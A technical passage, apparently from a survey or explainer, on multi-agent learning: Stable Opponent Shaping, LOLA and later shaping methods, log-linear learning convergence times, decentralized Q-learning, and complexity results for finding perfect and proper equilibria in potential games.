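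$$S=\frac{1-2\eta}{1-4\eta},$$

which is $4/3$ for $\eta=0.1$. The riders' average objective is then $-4/9$ instead of 0. For $\eta>1/4$ LOLA doesn't converge at all.

### Stable Opponent Shaping

Letcher and colleagues scale the shaping term by a number $p$ between 0 and 1, which they choose afresh at each update:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,(g_0+p\,\eta\chi).$$

With $p=0$ this is LookAhead and with $p=1$ it is LOLA. *Stable Opponent Shaping* (SOS) sets $p$ to the smaller of two values, using constants $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1:

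- **Alignment with LookAhead.** If $\langle\chi,g_0\rangle\ge0$, then $p_1=1$. Otherwise $p_1=\min\{1,\;a\|g_0\|^2/(-\eta\langle\chi,g_0\rangle)\}$.
- **Fading near fixed points.** If $\|g\|<b$, then $p_2=\|g\|^2$. Otherwise $p_2=1$.

Suppose the riders are at LOLA's resting point with $\eta=0.1$ and $a=b=0.5$. For each rider, the look-ahead direction is $-0.533$ and the shaping term is $+0.533$, so they cancel. The alignment rule gives $p=0.5$, which changes the direction to $-0.267$, and $S$ falls from 1.333 to 1.28 in one update. As $S$ approaches 1, the second rule determines $p$ and the shaping shrinks toward zero.

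The alignment rule guarantees that SOS converges only to *fixed points*, where every agent's own gradient is zero. By construction,

$$\langle g_0+p\,\eta\chi,\;g_0\rangle\;\ge\;(1-a)\,\|g_0\|^2 .$$

If the updates converge, the left side tends to zero, so $g_0=0$ at the limit. For small $\eta$ the matrix $I+\eta M_o$ is invertible, so $g=0$ there too. LOLA has no such rule, and on the tandem game it converges to a point where $g\neq0$.

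The fading rule makes SOS behave like LookAhead close to a fixed point. There $p=\|g\|^2$, because $p_1$ shrinks no faster than $\|g\|$ and is therefore larger than $\|g\|^2$. The shaping term is second order in the distance from the point, so to first order a deviation evolves under the matrix $I+\eta(I+\eta M_o)M$. Letcher and colleagues derive two results from this for smooth objectives and small enough $\eta$.

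They call a fixed point *stable* if $M$ is invertible and $v^\top Mv\le0$ for every joint direction $v$. They prove that at such a point all eigenvalues of $(I+\eta M_o)M$ have negative real parts, so SOS converges from any start close enough. In the contest, for example, the eigenvalues change from $\pm3i$ to $-9\eta\pm3i$. At a strict saddle, $M$ has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, and for small $\eta$ so does $(I+\eta M_o)M$. Some deviations therefore grow, and by the stable manifold argument, the set of nearby starting points that converge to the saddle has zero volume. LookAhead also has both guarantees.

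### What SOS did in experiments

The main test was the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.96. Each agent has five parameters, which set its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each agent's loss per round is 2 under permanent defection and 1 under permanent cooperation. Letcher and colleagues ran each method 300 times from random starting points, with $a=0.5$ and $b=0.1$. SOS and LOLA mostly learned *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last action, and their average loss was close to 1. LookAhead, plain gradient play and two other methods designed for stability mostly defected. Letcher and colleagues chose a small $b$ because learners that lose their shaping term too early may settle at a poor fixed point such as permanent defection.

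In the tandem game, the average loss over 300 runs with $\eta=0.1$ was 0 for SOS and $4/9$ for LOLA, matching the formulas. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this game, because its fixed points form a line and $M$ is singular.

The third test was a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces samples and another is trained to tell them from real data. The data formed several clusters. Plain gradient play kept jumping between clusters, and LookAhead covered them all only after a very long time. SOS, LOLA and the two stability methods covered them within 8,000 iterations. LOLA often drifted away between 8,000 and 10,000 iterations, but SOS did not.

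### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantees hold only near a fixed point, so they do not rule out cycles or divergence from a distant start. SOS also avoids the same saddles as gradient play, including the good ones. Near $(0,0)$ in the two-rival game, looking ahead with $\eta=0.1$ makes the rivals leave faster, at 12% per update instead of 10%. The linear-quadratic equilibria that are strict saddles repel SOS for the same reason.

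A stable fixed point need not be an equilibrium. Suppose $J_1=xy+x^4$ and $J_2=-xy$. At $(0,0)$ the game Hessian is a pure rotation, so the point is stable and SOS converges to it from nearby, but agent 1 could still gain $x^4$ by moving alone. The attracting point in the earlier example, where agent 2 makes its worst choice, is neither stable in this sense nor a strict saddle. The theorems don't cover it, but SOS converges there too if $\eta$ is small, because its eigenvalues then barely differ from those of $M$.

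A stable fixed point is not necessarily a good outcome either. The riders' average objective is $S-S^2$, which is 0 at the fixed points and $1/4$ at $S=1/2$.

The method also requires each agent to know the others' gradients and how they change with its own policy, and the rules for $p$ use the gradients of all agents. The prediction assumes that the others take plain gradient steps, which is false if they use SOS too. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adds that LOLA's higher derivatives are noisy when agents estimate them from samples, and that LOLA considers only the next update.

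### Later shaping methods

Later work has mostly tried to remove these requirements. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) reviews the main methods:

| Method | What it uses about the other agent | Saddle guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| LookAhead, SOS | parameters, payoffs and learning rule | yes, local |
| LOLA and DiCE, which estimates LOLA's terms from samples | the same | no |
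| COLA, which trains networks to make both agents' predictions consistent | the same | no |
| POLA | the same, or a model of the policy fitted to observed actions | no |
| LOQA, Advantage Alignment | estimates of its action values | no |
| Reciprocator, LIO | its returns, to which both methods tie rewards | no |

Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues published in 2025, needs no second derivatives. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula, which replaces agent $i$'s advantage in an ordinary policy-gradient method with

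$$A_i^*(t)=A_i(t)+\beta\gamma\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_i(k)\Big)A_j(t).$$

If agent $i$ has done well so far, it favours actions that benefit the others, and if it has done badly, it favours actions that hurt them. For example, with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, suppose an action has an advantage of $-0.5$ for agent $i$ and $+1$ for agent $j$. If agent $i$'s only earlier advantage was $+1$ in the previous step, the action's adjusted advantage is $+0.31$. If it was $-1$, the adjusted advantage is $-1.31$. This behaviour resembles tit-for-tat. The formula also works with more than two agents.

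Chris Lu and colleagues introduced *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (M-FOS) in 2022. It treats the other agent's whole learning process, not just its next update, as a game, and learns a policy for influencing that process without a model of the other agent. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that LOLA had rediscovered tit-for-tat, while M-FOS found a strategy that game theorists had identified only recently. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) studies influence through beliefs, building on a method in which an agent estimates what an observer infers about the agent's hidden role.

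The guarantee that SOS avoids saddles does not extend to these methods, because its proof requires the shaping term to fade near a fixed point. In Advantage Alignment, $\beta$ stays constant, so the shaping term can still move the agents when every ordinary gradient is zero. M-FOS follows the gradient of a different game, so even if it avoided saddles there, it could still stop at a saddle of the original game.

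## What stronger guarantees cost in time

Most of the guarantees so far only ensure convergence to a stationary point or a local optimum, and in the coordination game $(0,0)$ is both. Under some older rules, agents occasionally make losing moves at random, and the team is guaranteed to spend almost all its time at the best joint action in the long run. But the time needed to reach this long-run behaviour can grow exponentially as the guarantee gets tighter.

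### Log-linear learning

In *log-linear learning*, which Lawrence Blume analysed in 1993, one agent at a time revises its action while the others repeat theirs. A random draw decides who revises. Agent $i$ then picks action $a$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{U_i(a,\,a_{-i})/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{U_i(a',\,a_{-i})/\tau}},$$

where $U_i(a,a_{-i})$ is its payoff against the others' current actions and $\tau$ is a *temperature*. At a low temperature the agent nearly always takes its best reply, and at a high one it picks almost at random.

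When two joint actions differ only in agent $i$'s choice, the probability of moving from the first to the second, divided by the probability of moving back, is $e^{(U_i'-U_i)/\tau}$, where $U_i$ and $U_i'$ are the agent's payoffs at the first and the second. In a potential game, this payoff difference equals the difference in $\Phi$. Moves in the two directions are therefore equally frequent when each joint action occurs with a frequency proportional to $e^{\Phi/\tau}$. As $\tau$ falls, this distribution concentrates on the maximum of $\Phi$.

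In the coordination game at $\tau=0.5$, an agent revising at $(0,0)$ chooses between payoffs of 0 and −1 and picks the lower one 12% of the time. After such a mistake, the next revision is equally likely to undo it or to complete the move to the better corner, $(1,1)$. Reaching that corner takes about $2e^{1/\tau}+3$ revisions on average.

| Temperature | Revisions from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ | Share of time at $(1,1)$ | Revisions from $(1,1)$ to $(0,0)$ |
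|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 61% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 85% | 120 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 99.3% | 44,000 |
| 0.1 | 44,000 | 99.995% | 970 million |

The exponent is the loss an agent must accept, divided by the temperature. If the loss from a mismatch is 10 instead of 1, the wait at $\tau=0.5$ rises from 18 revisions to about 970 million, but the long-run share of time at $(1,1)$ hardly changes.

Agents can also start with a high temperature and lower it over time, but they have to lower it very slowly. If the temperature at revision $t$ is $1/\ln t$, the chance of leaving $(0,0)$ for $(1,1)$ at that revision is about $1/(2t)$. These chances add up to infinity, so the pair eventually escapes, but the probability that it is still stuck shrinks only like $1/\sqrt t$. If the temperature is instead $1/(2\ln t)$, the chances are about $1/(2t^2)$ and have a finite sum, so the pair may stay at $(0,0)$ forever.

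### A bound for finite time

Until recently, general potential games had only long-run guarantees. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, bound the time until the expected potential is within $\epsilon$ of its maximum. Payoffs and potential lie between 0 and 1, and each of $N$ agents has $A\ge4$ actions. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best and second-best values of $\Phi$. It is then enough to take

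$$\frac1\tau\approx\frac{\ln(4A^N/\epsilon)}{\max\{\epsilon/2,\,\Delta\}},\qquad t\;\ge\;\frac{25\,N^2A^5}{16\pi^2}\,e^{4/\tau}\Big(\ln\ln A^N+\ln\tfrac1\tau+2\ln\tfrac4\epsilon\Big).$$

The first formula accounts for the number of inferior joint actions. Each has at most $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$ times the weight of the best one, but there can be almost $A^N$ of them, so they can together outweigh it unless the temperature is low. The second formula comes from a bound on how fast the influence of the random process's starting point fades.

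With the value of $1/\tau$ substituted, the time grows like $A^N/\epsilon$ raised to the power $4/\max\{\epsilon/2,\Delta\}$. Maddux and colleagues call this polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, which is true for a fixed game, but the power is 40 when $\Delta=0.1$. The bound is also very loose on small problems. For example, the theorem applies to the coordination game if its payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and each agent is given two extra actions that always earn 0. For $\epsilon=0.1$, the theorem's bound is then about $10^{26}$ revisions, but direct calculation shows that about 1,000 are enough at the temperature given by the theorem.

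The exponential growth in $N$ is unavoidable without further assumptions, because maximising a general potential is NP-hard. A simpler example shows the same limit for agents who learn only from rewards. Suppose 20 agents, each with two actions, earn 1 when all choose action 1 and 0 otherwise. Every reward is 0 until they find that combination, and a search without repeats takes about 520,000 tries on average.

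The time bound becomes polynomial in the number of agents $N$, rather than exponential, when agents are interchangeable, meaning that only the number choosing each action matters. There are then at most about $N^A$ distinct situations instead of $A^N$. *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games* (Borowski and Marden, 2015) modifies the rule for games in which payoffs depend on aggregate behaviour within a few populations. The modified rule's worst-case convergence time is roughly linear in the number of players, even when players come and go.

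The rule also requires the revising agent to know what each of its actions would earn. In a variant called *binary* log-linear learning, the agent compares its current action with only one alternative. Maddux and colleagues prove a similar convergence time for this variant and show that small errors in the payoffs or in the rule have only a limited harmful effect.

### Teams that see only their own rewards

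Log-linear learning covers repeated games without states. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, treat games with states in which each agent observes the state, its own actions and its own costs, and need not know that other agents exist. Time is divided into long *exploration phases*:

1. During a phase, every agent keeps one deterministic baseline policy, apart from occasional random actions, and estimates action values by Q-learning. The environment is stationary because nobody changes policy.
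2. At the end, an agent whose baseline is nearly a best reply keeps it.
3. Any other agent keeps its baseline with probability $\lambda$ (its *inertia*) and otherwise switches to a random near-best reply.

Inertia stops the agents from alternating forever between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, because eventually only one of them switches. If the phases are long enough, the joint policy converges to an equilibrium with probability 1. In the coordination game, a mismatched pair is equally likely to end at $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$, and a pair at $(0,0)$ stays there.

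In *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019) have each agent remember its recent scores. An agent's score is the estimated cost of its policy summed over all states, computed after each phase. Its *aspiration level* is the lowest score in its last $W$ phases plus a small tolerance. If the policy meets this level, the agent follows the rule above and draws a random policy with a small probability $\gamma$. Otherwise, it draws a random policy with a much larger probability $\kappa$. The window $W$ is finite because a lucky estimate could otherwise permanently set a level that no policy can reach.

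The guarantee rests on an idealised version in which agents know whether the joint policy is optimal. In each phase they leave an optimal joint policy with probability at most $\ell$, the sum of all agents' $\gamma$. From any other, they jump to an optimal one with probability at least $h$. To get $h$, divide each agent's $\kappa$ by the number of its deterministic policies and multiply the results. The long-run share of phases at the optimum is therefore at least

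$$\frac{h}{h+\ell}.$$

For the coordination game with $\gamma=0.001$ and $\kappa=0.5$, this is 96.9%, and the exact share with $\lambda=0.5$ is about 99.5%. A pair that starts at $(0,0)$ and has never encountered a better outcome takes about 2,000 phases to find $(1,1)$.

The same formula shows how the time required grows. With two actions and ten states, each agent has 1,024 policies, and two dissatisfied agents hit on a unique best pair of policies by chance about once in 4 million phases. Best replies may lead there sooner, but nothing guarantees it. Each phase is a full run of Q-learning, and the theorem establishes only that a sufficient phase length exists. In *Policy Optimization and Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Mean-variance Team Stochastic Games*, Hu and Xia give this reliance on random exploration as a likely cause of low sample efficiency and slow convergence.

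If the agents know roughly what they can achieve, they can fix their aspiration levels in advance. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove convergence to the best joint policies with probability 1, provided the levels separate those policies from all others. In the coordination game, any required reward between 0 and 1 singles out $(1,1)$. If the requirement is −0.5, $(0,0)$ also meets it, and if it is above 1, the agents are permanently dissatisfied.

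*Safe Experimentation Dynamics*, which Yongacoglu and colleagues describe, is an older and simpler rule for games without states. Each agent remembers its best reward so far and the action that earned it, repeats that action, and sometimes tries another. If each agent in the coordination game tries action 1 in 10% of rounds, they reach $(1,1)$ after about 100 rounds and remember it, however large the penalty for a mismatch. With $n$ agents, this takes about $10^n$ rounds. If rewards are noisy, an agent can get a high reward from a bad action by luck and keep repeating that action.

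### Random restarts

A team can instead run gradient play from several random starts and keep the best result. With 22% of starts ending at $(0,0)$, every run in a set of five fails about once in 1,800 sets. When the penalty for a mismatch is 10, this happens about once in 52 sets.

Restarts become less useful as the team grows. Suppose 50 separate pairs play the coordination game and the team sees only the total reward. One random start takes every pair to its better corner with probability $(7/9)^{50}$, or about 1 in 290,000. Log-linear learning does much better because an agent's choice affects only its own pair. At $\tau=0.5$, each pair first reaches $(1,1)$ after about 900 revisions by the whole team.

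### What gradient methods cannot do

Restarts and random moves address poor optima, but reaching any optimum can also take a very long time. On the chain of saddles that Du and colleagues constructed, gradient descent takes exponentially long to escape even when its starting point is drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and it does not come near a second-order stationary point during that time.

Du and colleagues give two other examples, which are less worrying and which they call unnatural. In one, the learner starts in an extremely thin band around the line that leads into a saddle. In the other, it first slides down a long slope on which the coordinate it needs for escape halves at every step. After $R$ steps on the slope, that coordinate is $2^{-R}$ of its original size. It then grows by half per step at the saddle, so escape takes about $1.7R$ steps. Escaping one saddle therefore takes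 only a constant multiple of the time spent approaching it, and the delay is exponential only if the start is exponentially far away. However, Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, constructs a two-dimensional case with what Zuo considers a reasonable starting rule, and concludes that randomness is essential for escaping efficiently.

Adding noise to the updates removes the delay at strict saddles, but other limits apply even to the modest goal of making the gradient small. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) proves that no deterministic method using only function values and gradients can beat the following rates on every function in the class.

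| What is smooth | Steps to reach gradient length $\epsilon$, at least of order | Factor for ten times the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | 100 |
| The gradient and the Hessian | $\epsilon^{-12/7}$ | 52 |
| All derivatives | $\epsilon^{-8/5}$ | 40 |

Plain gradient descent already achieves the first rate. If the function is convex, an accelerated method needs only about $\epsilon^{-1}\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps. The companion paper, *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017), notes that a short gradient does not by itself imply optimality, so these step counts are for reaching points that may still be saddles. The hard functions have very many variables and no special structure. A team's objective often has structure, which the $k$-step method used to obtain a $1/T$ rate for its value.

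Constraints cause a different kind of trouble. Let agent 1 choose $x$ between 0 and 1 and agent 2 choose $u$ between −1 and 1, with the shared objective

$$J=x^2-(1+x)\,u^2 .$$

The slopes of $J$ in $x$ and $u$ are $2x-u^2$ and $-2(1+x)u$. From $(0.1,\,0.9)$ with steps of 0.1, $x$ reaches 0 after two updates. It stays there because its slope is negative as long as $u\neq0$, while $u$ shrinks towards 0. The pair ends at $(0,0)$, where $J=0$, although agent 1 could raise $J$ to 1 on its own. Roughly 5% of random starts end this way, but almost none would without the bounds.

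*The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 result by Maher Nouiehed, Jason Lee and Meisam Razaviyayn that random starts can often fail in this way under constraints. The same work shows that even checking the second-order conditions is then NP-hard. Without constraints, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is enough to check them. At a corner, agents can move only in some directions, so the eigenvalues may not be enough. For example, if $x$ and $y$ are probabilities, the Hessians of $J=xy$ and $J=-xy$ both have eigenvalues 1 and −1. At $(0,0)$, $xy$ rises when both probabilities rise, but $-xy$ rises only if one of them becomes negative, so $(0,0)$ is a local optimum of $-xy$. With $n$ agents, the check must determine whether any combination of non-negative moves increases $J$, and there are $2^n-1$ groups of agents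 that might have to move.

### Why equilibria can be hard to find

Reaching a pure equilibrium, in which no agent randomises, can also take exponentially long. Suppose each agent is a node in a network and chooses one of two sides, and every agent's reward is the total weight of the links between the sides. The pure equilibria are the divisions that no single node can improve by switching. From some starting divisions, improving one node at a time takes exponentially many switches, whatever order the nodes switch in. This explains why the algorithm that updates agents in turn has no useful general bound on its number of rounds.

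Other algorithms may not do better. In 2004, Alex Fabrikant, Christos Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar proved that finding a pure equilibrium of a potential game is *PLS-complete*. PLS is the class of problems that ask for a point that no local step improves, where each step is quick to compute but reaching such a point may take a huge number of steps. A fast algorithm for one PLS-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them, but nobody has found one.

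### Refined equilibria

Anagnostides and colleagues ask whether learners can at least avoid equilibria that exist only because of ties. The standard refinement is Reinhard Selten's *perfect equilibrium* (1975). Suppose every agent may make mistakes, so that each action has probability at least $\epsilon$. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of such games as $\epsilon$ goes to zero.

In the game with $J=xy$, $(0,0)$ is a tie because neither agent can change the payoff alone. If the partner sometimes plays action 1 by accident, action 1 becomes strictly better, so $(0,0)$ is not a perfect equilibrium. With a mismatch penalty of 1, rare accidents don't change the best reply, so $(0,0)$ remains perfect. Every strict equilibrium is perfect, so requiring perfection rules out the tie in the first game but not the inferior strict optimum in the second.

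Roger Myerson's *proper equilibrium* (1978) also requires worse mistakes to be much rarer. For example, the $J=xy$ game could have a third action that earns −9 against action 1 and −7 against anything else. If a partner at action 0 makes both mistakes with probability $\epsilon$, action 1 earns $\epsilon-9\epsilon=-8\epsilon$ and action 0 earns $-7\epsilon$, so $(0,0)$ becomes perfect. If the partner makes the worse mistake only with probability $\epsilon^2$, action 1 is better again, so $(0,0)$ is not proper.

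The learning rule is gradient play with every probability kept at or above $\epsilon$. This shrinks the set of permitted policies, whereas perturbed gradient descent pushes the policy at random. In the $J=xy$ game with $\epsilon=0.01$, starting from the lowest permitted point $(0.01,0.01)$, each update with step size 0.1 raises both probabilities by 10%, and they come close to $(1,1)$ after about 48 updates. Without the floor, gradient play started at exactly $(0,0)$ never moves.

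The floor matters even more when the agents' payoffs differ. Suppose agent 1 plays a bad action with probability $r$, agent 2 plays one with probability $c$, and the potential is $-r(1+c)$. Agent 1 also receives a bonus whenever agent 2 plays its good action. From $r=c=0.5$ with steps of 0.1, $r$ reaches 0 after four updates. Agent 2's slope is $-r$, which is now zero, so $c$ stops at 0.39 and agent 1 loses 39% of the bonus. With a floor of 0.01 on all probabilities, $c$ keeps falling by 0.001 per update and reaches the floor after about 380 more updates. A floor of 0.001 makes this last stage take ten times as many updates. Anagnostides and colleagues plot a similar two-by-two game. Ordinary gradient play often stops at equilibria with much lower total payoff than the best one, while the version with a floor of 0.01 reaches the best one from all four starting points shown.

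In general, projected gradient steps reach a first-order stationary point of accuracy $\delta$ in order $1/\delta^2$ iterations. What that buys depends on the game:

- **Polymatrix games**, where payoffs are sums over pairs of agents. Some floor that takes only polynomially many digits to write down is small enough for the method, followed by rounding, to give an exact perfect equilibrium. A number with that many digits can still be exponentially small, so the number of iterations can be exponential.
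- **General potential games.** The floor may have to be doubly exponentially small. Anagnostides and colleagues build a game with $4n+1$ agents and two actions each in which the perturbed game has an equilibrium far from every true equilibrium for all floors down to $2^{-2^n}$. With 41 agents that is below $10^{-308}$, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to store at full precision.

An algorithm can also treat $\epsilon$ as a symbol smaller than any positive number. Agents switching to better replies then compare payoffs without the trembles first and use the coefficient of $\epsilon$ to break ties. This avoids listing every tied policy, which made one version of the earlier tie test slow. The process always ends at a pure perfect equilibrium, and finding such an equilibrium is PLS-complete, so it is no harder in general than finding any pure equilibrium. The same holds for proper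 equilibria. But the symbolic version of gradient play fails. In the $J=xy$ game, each step multiplies a probability of order $\epsilon$ by a constant, so the probability is still infinitesimal after any fixed number of steps, and the method returns $(0,0)$.

Trembles can shorten or lengthen the search. One example adds two agents to the network game, each choosing "default" or "escape". If both choose "escape", everyone gets a very large reward, plus a bonus for each node on the left side. Starting from "default", neither agent gains by switching alone, so ordinary improvement has to complete the exponentially long search over the network. With trembles, each gains a little by switching immediately, so both do, and the other agents follow in at most one move per node. In another game, three agents vote on each node's side, and the team receives a small penalty if the vote is split on two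 or more nodes. Ordinary improvement stops quickly at an arbitrary division of the nodes, while the version with trembles can take exponentially many steps.

Checking that a joint action is a perfect equilibrium can be harder than finding one. When three agents share one objective, a fast algorithm finds a perfect equilibrium by picking the largest entry in the perturbed payoff table. But deciding whether a given joint action is perfect is NP-hard, because it requires considering every way the agents might tremble.

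Refined equilibria are easy to compute in some classes of game. Anagnostides and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for games in which drivers share an origin, a destination and a road network. But a refined equilibrium isn't necessarily a good outcome. In congestion games whose delays are polynomials of degree $d$, the worst perfect or proper equilibrium can still have a social cost $d^{\Omega(d)}$ times the optimum.

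### Worst cases and ordinary problems

An NP-hardness or PLS-completeness result suggests that no algorithm is fast on every game in a family, but it does not show that any particular game is hard. In the network game, for instance, searches take exponentially long only when the link weights span an exponentially large range. If the weights are whole numbers that total 1,000, each switch gains at least 1, so the search ends within 1,000 switches. The same limit applies to a team whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and whose agents ignore gains below 0.001. The team then stops at an approximate equilibrium, which is often all that noisy reward estimates can support.

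The general bounds also do not account for structure. The 50 separate pairs have $2^{100}$ joint actions, but each pair learns at its own speed. A real team's learning time depends on how many agents must change together before any of them benefits, which a count of joint actions does not measure.

Learning can be very slow even on small problems. The coordination game with a mismatch penalty of 10 has two agents, two actions and no states. Its solution is obvious from the four payoffs, but log-linear learning at temperature 0.1 needs about $5\times10^{43}$ revisions to leave $(0,0)$.
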